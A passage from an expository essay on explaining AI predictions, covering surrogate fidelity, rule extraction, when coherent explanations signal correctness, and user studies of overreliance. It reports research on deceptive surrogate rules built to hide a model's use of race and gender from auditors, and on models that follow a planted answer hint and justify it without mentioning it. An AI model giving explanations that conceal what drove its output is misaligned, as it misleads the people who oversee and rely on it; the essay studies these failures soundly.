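Both methods compare the model's output for one case with its output for others, and neither definition uses the true label, y. When f(x) is wrong, a perfect explanation shows that the model would give the same label to every case that meets the conditions. Readers who take this as evidence that the label is correct will have a more persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

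### How fidelity limits accuracy

We can infer something about the rules' accuracy from their fidelity if we also know how accurate the model is. Suppose a model with two possible labels labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a set of rules agrees with it on 950. In each of the other 50 cases, the rules give the opposite label, so exactly one of the two is right. The rules' accuracy therefore depends on how many of those 50 cases the model gets right.

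| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the rules right | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All where the model is right | 850 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 85% |
| In proportion to the model's right and wrong cases | 855 | 95 | 45 | 5 | 86% |
| All where the model is wrong | 900 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% |

The rules are therefore right in between 85% and 95% of cases. If their disagreements with the model are unrelated to its errors, their accuracy is close to the bottom of that range, because most of the answers they contradict are right. In every row, the rules also reproduce between 50 and 100 of the model's mistakes, and these count towards their fidelity.

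The effect of a disagreement depends on whether the lender uses the network or the rules to make decisions. If the lender uses the network and the rules only explain its predictions, the lender has no usable reason to give for those 50 decisions, because the rules predict the opposite label. If the lender uses the rules instead, those 50 applicants get a different decision, which may be better or worse.

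A simple model fitted to a complex one can disagree with it in just the cases where the complex model was most useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to its predictions. The scores are R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The linear surrogate scored 0.92 at matching the network, but only 0.67 at predicting the real costs. The network scored 0.87 on real costs. An ordinary linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78, so it was a better simple model of insurance costs than the surrogate.

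Eshbaugh also trained a network on house prices, leaving out areas with the lowest and highest incomes. A linear surrogate had about the same fidelity to the network in middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of about 0.65. But the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas and better in the high-income ones.

### Recent rule extraction

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rules to imitate a neural network. The program starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it matches the network's output. It then combines and mutates the best ones for 200 generations. They used breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, training on patients whose measurements were in the middle of the range and testing on both typical and extreme patients.

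The search optimises the rules' fidelity to the network, but the published results measure accuracy. In one breast cancer test, the network classified 100% of typical patients correctly and the rules 94.7%. For patients with extreme values, the network classified 75.9% correctly and the rules 90.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules captured general principles and the network did not. The rules' higher accuracy on patients with extreme values is an advantage for diagnosis, but it makes them a poor explanation of the network for those patients, because a 15-point gap means the two disagree in at least 15% of cases.

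Kodavanti and colleagues also compared rules evolved from the network with rules evolved directly from the recorded labels. On typical patients, the rules from the network were more accurate in seven of nine comparisons, but in only four when the program also rewarded short rule sets. In the breast cancer test above, rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from about 39 to 1.5, while accuracy stayed at 94.7%.

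In a third experiment, the program had no patient data and fitted the rules to the network's outputs for random inputs. Accuracy on typical patients fell in all nine tests, in one case from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the drop to regions where the network had little training data and was unreliable, because the program had evolved rules to match the network there too.

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented a different pipeline in *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026). They train a network, fit a decision tree to its predictions, and turn each path through the tree into a rule, which gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. They then estimate how much each rule contributes to the predictions, drop those that contribute little, and compile the rest into a neuro-symbolic network. Four rules remained for breast cancer, with an accuracy of 92%, compared with 94% for the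 original network. Eight remained for diabetes, with an accuracy of 73%, compared with 77%.

These figures also measure accuracy, not fidelity. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures, but give no figure for it. They warn that the tree approximates the network, and that only the step from tree to rules is exact. Pruning may take the rules further from the network. The full sets scored 89% and 72%, so pruning made the predictions slightly more accurate, but this does not show that they became more like the network's.

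*xDNN(ASP)* (2026), another system for extracting rules from networks, produced rules with 94% accuracy from a network with 96.3% accuracy, and the paper treats the rules' accuracy as evidence of high fidelity. The arithmetic above also gives a range for fidelity from the two accuracies. If a model's accuracy is a and the rules' accuracy on the same cases is r, fidelity is between a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|.

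| Rules | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the rules | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodavanti and colleagues, breast cancer, typical patients | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Kodavanti and colleagues, breast cancer, extreme patients | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |
| Alsowail and colleagues, breast cancer | 94% | 92% | 86% to 98% |
| Alsowail and colleagues, diabetes | 77% | 73% | 50% to 96% |
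| *xDNN(ASP)* | 96.3% | 94% | 90.3% to 97.7% |

When the rules and the network are both highly accurate, fidelity has to be fairly high too. For diabetes, the range of possible fidelity is so wide that the eight rules could in principle disagree with the network on half the patients.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) do report fidelity in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, a study of networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. They compute an abductive explanation for each item and then train decision trees on these explanations, using the network's predictions as labels. Compared with an earlier method, fidelity was up to 30.2% higher and there were up to 83.8% fewer rules. Each abductive explanation is guaranteed to hold for its item, but the general rules again only approximate the network.

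### Rudin's argument, and the case for approximations

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

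Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates that stand in for a whole model. An abductive explanation avoids it by covering fewer cases, so it can be much simpler than the model and still never be wrong about the model's output in those cases. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks built so that, under certain conditions, a logical formula represents them exactly. This fits Rudin's argument well, because such a network is itself interpretable.

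A user can also find some of the 10% by running the rules and the model and comparing their labels. It is harder to find out whether they agree for the same reason. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of using open language models to explain closed ones, found that two models can agree in their predictions but differ in which features matter. Even explanations from one method can differ. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) generated five rule-based explanations for the same case from the same data, and these varied because the method relied on random samples.

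Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica mistook an explanation of their own model for an explanation of COMPAS. They fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not use race directly.

Defenders of approximations reply that people who debug or audit a model can use explanations as leads. Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for a re-arrest model whose conditions included being male and black, and concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. The "What" anchor similarly exposed a fault in the question-answering system. An auditor can easily test the re-arrest rule instead of trusting it, by changing only a defendant's recorded race and running the model again. Rudin accepts that many of these methods produce useful summaries of a model's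 predictions, but would like people to stop calling them explanations. Rudin also warns that a developer with an opaque model and a surrogate has two models to troubleshoot.

I think the reply succeeds for faults that an explanation brings to light.

Auditors can conclude much less from an explanation that shows no problem than from one that does, because a surrogate can match a model closely and still leave out the features that matter most.

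### Rules that hide what a model uses

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built such surrogates. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

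Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It was 83.3% accurate. It consisted of readable rules, so they could show it to some students directly. They also fitted three other rule sets to its outputs, controlling which features appeared. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the fitted sets and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

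| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same classifier, with the same errors. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large, and fidelity cannot explain them because it barely varied. In a follow-up, six other students could request different explanations of the classifier, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

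Even perfect fidelity would not have prevented the deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value in the data. The model predicts 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate predicts 1 when x₁ is at least 0. They always agree, so fidelity is 100%, but the surrogate omits the feature that the model uses. Real features are rarely so closely correlated, but several together can reveal a person's race almost as well as one perfectly correlated feature would.

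The trick depends on testing the rules only on data in which the correlation holds. An abductive explanation of this model would have to include x₂, because the solver also considers cases in which x₁ and x₂ differ. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for surrogates along similar lines. Besides having similar probabilities and accuracy, a surrogate must agree with the model on individual cases, since two models can be equally accurate by getting different cases right. It must also pass an intervention test, which excludes rules that match the model only while its internal workings are left unchanged. Outsiders need access to the model to run such tests, and a lender that publishes only its fitted rules does not provide that access.

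## How much a coherent explanation says about the label

An applicant who receives a faithful explanation still doesn't know whether the prediction is true. The explanation is evidence about that, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its right predictions that have a coherent explanation, and w the share of its wrong predictions that have one. The chance that a prediction with a coherent explanation is right is then

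ar / (ar + (1 − a)w).

Two hypothetical systems each get 800 of 1,000 predictions right. The first gives coherent explanations for 784 of its right predictions and 190 of its wrong ones, so a coherent explanation raises the chance that a prediction is right from 80% to 80.5% (784/974). The second gives coherent explanations for 720 of its right predictions and 60 of its wrong ones, which raises the chance to 92.3% (720/780).

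| | Right predictions with a coherent explanation | Wrong predictions with a coherent explanation | Chance of being right if coherent | Chance of being right if incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 98% | 95% | 80.5% | 61.5% |
| Second system | 90% | 30% | 92.3% | 36.4% |

The first system's explanations are coherent more often, but their coherence is nearly worthless as evidence because its wrong predictions have coherent explanations too. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of r to w, so a study that looks only at right predictions can't measure it. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, an annotator read 100 explanations that a language model had given for correct answers about clinical trial reports, and judged 99 of them consistent with the report, the question and the answer. We can estimate from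 this that r is about 99%, but we can't estimate w without also checking explanations for wrong answers.

The chance that a label is right, given a coherent explanation, also has an upper limit, because r cannot exceed 100%. That limit is the model's accuracy divided by the share of all its explanations that are coherent. In *SMARTER* (2025), a study of models that detect toxic language, more than 96% of explanations logically supported the predicted label. If a model like that were 80% accurate, a coherent explanation could raise the chance that its label is right to 83% at most.

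### When every explanation is coherent

The lender's three rules give a coherent explanation for every prediction, so r and w are both 100%. The rule list is 88% accurate, and a reader who learns only that its explanation is coherent should still think the prediction has an 88% chance of being right. The same is true of abductive explanations, since a solver can find one for any prediction, right or wrong.

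Knowing which rule applied can still be informative. If a loan officer sees that the lender used Rule 2 to refuse the nurse, and knows that this rule is right only 70% of the time, the officer's confidence in the prediction should fall from 88% to 70%. The officer learns this from the rule's record, not from the wording of the notice.

### Proofs and learned rules

Part of the appeal of a rule-based explanation is that it looks like a proof. We can write the nurse's refusal as one:

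1. Anyone with fewer than two missed payments, under a year in the job and a loan above 40% of income will default.
2. The nurse meets these conditions.
3. Therefore the nurse will default.

The logic is valid and the second line is true, but the first line is false because it held for only 35 of the 50 past borrowers it covered. The lender learned it from data as a useful generalisation, but the derivation uses it as a rule without exceptions.

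Unlike a coherent explanation for a prediction, a checked proof makes its conclusion certain, given the axioms. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(m + n), which is also even. Nobody needs to test this on new numbers, because there can be no exceptions.

People can still state the wrong problem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order and forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does would be sound.

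When a rule is learned, a coherent explanation guarantees only that the label follows from the rule and the facts. Checking the derivation again can't make the rule more reliable. In some classification tasks, though, rules define the labels, just as a rule defines the even numbers. For example, if a program correctly reads and adds two digits, the sum is right. In such tasks, a coherent explanation whose facts are true should be enough to show that the label is correct.

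### Explanations from language models

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, measured both halves of the Bayes calculation on early language models. One test used short made-up passages. A passage might state, among other facts, that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question would be who hangs out with a student. The other used harder questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, some included to mislead.

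An explanation was counted as consistent if the answer followed from it, and as factual if the passage supported what it stated. In one explanation, a manga series had 64 volumes, but the number in the passage was 24. That explanation was consistent, because the answer of 64 followed from it, but it was not factual.

The table shows what their percentages imply for InstructGPT, with 250 questions in each row.

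| Questions | Order | Explanations that were consistent | Accuracy overall | Accuracy if consistent | Accuracy if factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up passages | Answer first | 95% | 55% | 56% | 93% |
| Made-up passages | Explanation first | 65% | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | Answer first | 82% | 54% | 63% | 73% |
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | Explanation first | 91% | 62% | 67% | 76% |

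In the first row, explanations were consistent for 134 of the 137 right answers and 104 of the 113 wrong ones. They were factual for 120 of the right answers but only 9 of the wrong ones, so factuality was much stronger evidence that an answer was right. Consistency was the better signal only in the second row, where over a third of explanations were inconsistent.

Ye and Durrett used this to choose answers on the made-up passages. A program went through the model's five most likely answers and took the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check works so well because these answers can be deduced from the passage. It would not have helped in the nurse example, where all the facts were true.

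Those models are several generations old, but later ones also write coherent arguments for wrong answers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. The share of responses in which the answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

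Akimitsu doesn't report coherence separately for right and wrong answers, but the totals limit what those figures could be. Even if every incoherent response was wrong, at least 63% of the wrong answers to the original problems were coherent, and at least 70% of those to the altered ones. By the ceiling above, knowing that an explanation is coherent could raise the chance that the answer is right from 62% to at most 72% on the original problems, and from 49% to at most 58% on the altered ones. Akimitsu concludes that detecting these errors requires something outside the response, such as a verified answer or an independent solver.

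The rate of coherent wrong answers is high partly because a model can write an explanation to fit an answer it got some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. Models usually chose the suggested answer and justified it, often without mentioning the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

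When graders score each step of a long solution, coherence does seem to say something about whether the final answer is right. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), nearly all the steps were coherent when the final answer was right. When it was wrong, coherence was still fairly high on average but varied much more, because some solutions stayed coherent until a late mistake and others became incoherent early. An incoherent step is therefore a useful warning, but a solution without one may still be wrong.

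Faithfulness isn't a dependable sign of a correct label either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between the faithfulness of models' reasoning and the correctness of their answers, although models' confidence tended to be lower when their answers depended on something outside the relevant reasoning steps.

"Consistency" can also mean that a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) shows examples in which correct answers cluster together and incorrect ones are more scattered. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) has models regenerate part of their reasoning and uses differences between right and wrong attempts to choose an answer. This kind of evidence is often useful, but according to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), correct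 answers are not always more stable, and a model can settle on a wrong one very early. In Akimitsu's test, models with no separate reasoning mode repeated their answers slightly more often when the irrelevant passage was present, even though more of those answers were wrong.

### Rules that can disagree with the classifier

An explanation can be more informative if it can contradict the prediction. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUENT, a system that allows this. A classifier labels an image, and separate detectors identify which visual concepts are present. Experts supply rules linking the concepts to the labels. For example, bumble bees and "hairy leg bees" both have fuzzy bodies, but only hairy leg bees have dense hair on their hind legs.

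FLUENT then scores every rule, including those for labels that the classifier did not choose. The score combines two things:

- how often the classifier gives its chosen label to true members of the rule's class
- how well the detectors' reports fit the rule, given their error rates and how common each concept is

The highest-scoring rule becomes the explanation, and its share of the total score is its confidence.

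In an invented example with only those two kinds of bee and all else equal, the classifier outputs "bumble bee" and a detector reports dense hair on the hind legs. The classifier outputs "bumble bee" for 80% of bumble bees and 10% of hairy leg bees. The detector reports dense hair on 20% of bumble bees and 90% of hairy leg bees. The bumble bee rule scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the hairy leg rule scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so FLUENT picks the bumble bee rule with 64% confidence. With a weaker classifier, whose rates are 50% and 25%, the scores are 0.10 and 0.225, so FLUENT picks the hairy leg rule with 69% confidence and the explanation contradicts the classifier's label.

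Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained image networks. On synthetic images, three of them, all from the ResNet family, were between 39% and 51% accurate. The labels implied by FLUENT's rules were 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points more accurate. For the other nine networks, which were at least 94% accurate, using the rules' labels changed accuracy by no more than 0.7 points.

On photographs of bees, the rules lowered accuracy for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. One classifier was right 99.7% of the time and the rules only 85.8%, so the rules were wrong in nearly every disagreement. Mirhaji and colleagues note that a detector that does well on curated pictures may do worse in the field, where a bee's legs may be hidden. The test photographs were also among those used to estimate the classifier's error rates, which, if anything, should have helped the rules.

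A disagreement between the rule and the classifier is therefore a reason to recheck the prediction, but which one to believe depends on how reliable each has been on similar images. Even when they agree, the rule can be wrong. On the synthetic images, one network got 97.7% of labels right, but FLUENT chose the correct rule for only 75.0% of images. Each synthetic class had two rules, and FLUENT often chose the wrong one for the right class.

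Networks with higher average FLUENT confidence also tended to choose the correct rule more often. Across the 12 networks, the rank correlation was 0.92 on the synthetic images (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.64 on bees. When Mirhaji and colleagues compared nine training settings for a single network, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.93, depending on the network.

Mirhaji and colleagues stress that none of these correlations shows that confidence can identify which images FLUENT gets wrong. The network whose rules were right for 85.8% of bees had an average confidence of 96.7%. The score can also favor shorter rules, because rules that mention different concepts use different evidence.

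### Explanations that contradict one another

Suppose the lender uses a neural network and fits a separate rule to explain each prediction. The rule for one applicant is "under a year in the job, so default", and the rule for another is "no missed payments, so repay". Each rule gives the network's label for the applicant it was made for, but the two rules give opposite labels for the nurse, who meets both conditions.

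In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) measure how often this happens. For each case, they look at its neighbours, the most similar cases in the data. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different labels and at least 1% of the cases covered by either rule are covered by both. If one rule covers 10 neighbours, another covers 8, and 3 of these are covered by both, the overlap is 3/15, or 20%. Their score gives more weight to contradictions with a larger overlap and to rules that use the same features.

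They also repair the rules. A program finds the single condition that best separates the cases on which two rules disagree and adds it to the rule that is too general, as long as that rule still covers the case it was meant to explain. Across six datasets, this cut the contradiction score by 10.6% on average. The rules' F1 score, which measures how well their predictions match the recorded labels, rose by only 0.12%.

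Contradictions like these are a good reason not to apply one person's explanation to someone else. Bobek and Mozolewski didn't test whether a contradiction makes a wrong label more likely. The nearly unchanged F1 score gives little sign that it does, though the repair removed only a tenth of the contradiction.

They got a different result when they compared fitted rules with expert-written rules for recognising what a coal-cutting machine was doing from its sensor data. They kept the expert rules unchanged and narrowed any fitted rule that contradicted them. The contradiction score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15%. This is only one dataset, but it makes sense that a conflict with independent knowledge would be more informative than a conflict between two approximations of the same model.

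### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. In the results, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis involved many comparisons and didn't correct for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. It proposes testing a method on a network that has the same design as the one under study but random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and checking whether the explanation is equally plausible.

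To run the test, researchers choose a score for the quality of an explanation, such as its fidelity. They apply the method to the real network and to B random ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 5%, if none of them matches the real one. If three match it, p is 4/21, or about 19%, and the explanation is not much better than what the method finds in a network that has learned nothing.

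The paper tried this on BERT, a language model, by training simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the model's internal activity. The classifiers did well above guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. Much of the information was probably in the words themselves and was still there after the random processing.

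The paper's experiments don't include rules, but an analyst could easily test the lender's fitted rules this way. A random network still computes its labels from an applicant's data, so a short list of rules might imitate it with 95% fidelity. If so, 95% fidelity to the real network would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about borrowers. Nor is an explanation evidence that a label is right if it would look just as good for a random network's labels, which are no better than guesses.

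Passing the test shows only that an explanation reflects something the network learned, which may still be wrong about the nurse.

### Checks that do add evidence

The simplest check is to measure a rule's precision on new data. The data must be new because a program that tries many rules on the same data will find some that look good by luck. If it tries 1,000 useless rules, each covering ten cases with an even chance of being right about each, about 11 will be right at least nine times out of ten. The check also needs enough new cases. Rule 2 was right for 35 of 50 borrowers, which is compatible with a true precision from about 56% to 81%.

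Checking the facts helps when they might be wrong. Suppose a network reads the facts from payslips and misreads 10% of the cases that Rule 2 covers. The rule is right for 75% of the cases with correct facts and 25% of the misread cases, so its overall precision is 70%. If an employee checks the nurse's payslip and finds no mistake, the probability that the rule is right for her rises from 70% to 75%. The gain is modest because most of the errors come from exceptions to the rule.

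Looking for an equally good rule that supports another label can be more useful. Suppose 12 of the 50 borrowers under Rule 2 owned their homes, and 9 of those 12 repaid. Then Rule 2 was right for only 3 of the 12 homeowners (25%), but for 32 of the other 38 (84%). If the lender finds that the nurse owns her flat, it should expect her to repay. If she doesn't own it, the lender has a stronger reason to refuse her than Rule 2 alone provides.

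A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the predictions with a score of 80% are right. People can check this by grouping past predictions by score and counting how many in each group were right. Explanations can improve the score. Ye and Durrett used them this way in a task where the model decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adjusting InstructGPT's probabilities with 128 labelled examples gave 65.4% accuracy. When the adjustment also used the share of words in the explanation that came from the first sentence, accuracy rose to 68.5%.

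The lender shouldn't add up the gains from several checks as if they were independent, because two checks may catch the same errors. It would do better to find the past applicants who passed every check the nurse passed and count how many defaulted.

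## What people do when a wrong answer comes with a good explanation

The lender's checks are useful only if somebody carries them out. A loan officer who reads the nurse's notice could look up how often Rule 2 has been right, or ask her how long she has been a nurse. The officer could also find the notice sensible and refuse the loan without checking. Researchers study this kind of decision by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation, and recording what they do. Accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance, while rejecting it and giving the right answer counts as error recovery.

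An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy even as it leads them to follow more wrong advice. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions and the advice is right in 75 of them. An explanation leads them to follow right advice in six more cases and wrong advice in two more. They make four more right decisions than before, but they catch two fewer errors. To find out whether explanations help people spot mistakes, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

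### Rules for insulin doses

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of if-then rules. Healthy participants imagined having type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, they chose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. One group saw rules, another saw similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation. For example, a rule might be that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees.

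The first experiment tested whether 45 people understood the system, which was always right. After 18 practice cases, they predicted its advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor than the other two groups. They also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation, but they were not significantly better at predicting its advice. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the system had practically no correlation with how well they predicted its advice. The task may have been too easy to show much benefit, since even people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

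In the second experiment, with 45 new participants, the system's advice was right only 66.7% of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, a temperature above 26 °C called for a higher dose, but the system's threshold was 31 °C. An explanation could therefore state the system's rule accurately and still support the wrong dose. Participants had a fair chance to discover this, because they learned whether each decision was right in 18 practice cases.

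People who saw rules (p = .049) or examples (p < .001) followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation. Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. The result for rules is barely below .05, and it depends on leaving out one participant in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of right decisions.

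Van der Waa and colleagues did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, but the totals allow a rough estimate. With only two possible doses, following right advice always produces a right decision and following wrong advice a wrong one. If people follow the advice more often and their accuracy stays the same, half of the extra agreement must be with wrong advice. In 30 cases with 10 errors, following two more pieces of advice would then mean following one more of the 20 that were right and one more of the 10 that were wrong. Accuracy did rise slightly, though not significantly, so slightly more than half of the extra agreement may have been with right advice.

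The researchers had expected rules to improve decisions without being very persuasive, because rules are factual and don't include the system's past successes. Afterwards, several participants said they had wanted to know why a rule held. The explanation gave them the threshold but no reason to think it was correct.

### Lists of ingredients and similar meals

People do not necessarily trust the explanations that help them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 participants, 65 saw explanations, inductive for half the plates and deductive for the other half.

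An inductive explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI recognised. These lists resemble the facts in a neuro-symbolic system, though they were not if-then rules, because readers had to apply general knowledge about food to them. Some lists were false. In one example, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

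| | Inductive explanations | Deductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

When the AI's advice was right, explanations that showed similar plates worked about as well as those that listed ingredients. When the advice was wrong, people made significantly more correct decisions with similar plates (p = .01). Yet 65% of them said they had more trust in the AI when it listed ingredients.

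People who saw explanations got 74% of all plates right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the advice and 46% for those who worked alone. But for wrong advice, Buçinca and colleagues compared only the two kinds of explanation with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether ingredient lists are worse than no explanation when the AI errs.

In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer rather than make their own decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but this time they trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. Most people said the ingredient lists required more thought. People deciding about a meal can avoid that effort by accepting the advice without studying the explanation, but people predicting the AI's answer have to study it. This is a reason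 for caution about the anchors experiment, in which 26 students predicted a model's output, because people who can use a rule to predict a model may still not use it to catch the model's mistakes.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which explanations from language models had very different effects. One used visual puzzles, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. The other used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, in which people reason about a written argument. Each participant answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Each group had 20 people, who earned 10 shekels for every right answer.

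| Task and what people saw besides the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
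| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people recovered from errors less than half as often with explanations (13 of 80 decisions) as with probabilities (30 of 80). Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, and the differences in recovery across the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). The groups also received advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a network trained on such puzzles supplied the probabilities, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

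Recovering from a wrong AI answer was also hard because the puzzles were difficult. People who worked without AI got only 24.6% of them right, so many of those who distrusted the AI's answer would not have found a better one. For the same reason, seeing the AI's answer alone more than doubled accuracy. No form of extra information improved accuracy significantly further.

An earlier puzzle experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the image. They could change their answer after seeing each one. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the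 explanation. When the AI was wrong and people had initially disagreed with it, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

On the LSAT questions, people did best with language-model explanations, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues' pairwise tests support the gain in accuracy. The evidence that these explanations helped people correct errors is less clear, because they report exactly the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, and one may be a misprint.

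Probabilities helped little on the LSAT because the model, ChatGPT-5, often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better there partly because the questions, like the explanations, were in words. On a puzzle, the reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. But the experiments used different tasks, models and explanations, so they can't show which difference mattered.

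### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

In the LSAT experiment, explanations seemed to help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In other studies, they have mostly made people agree with the model more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs, specifications and the asking price, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the model's answers based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, some saw explanations in words, and some saw both.

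| What people saw besides the overall advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

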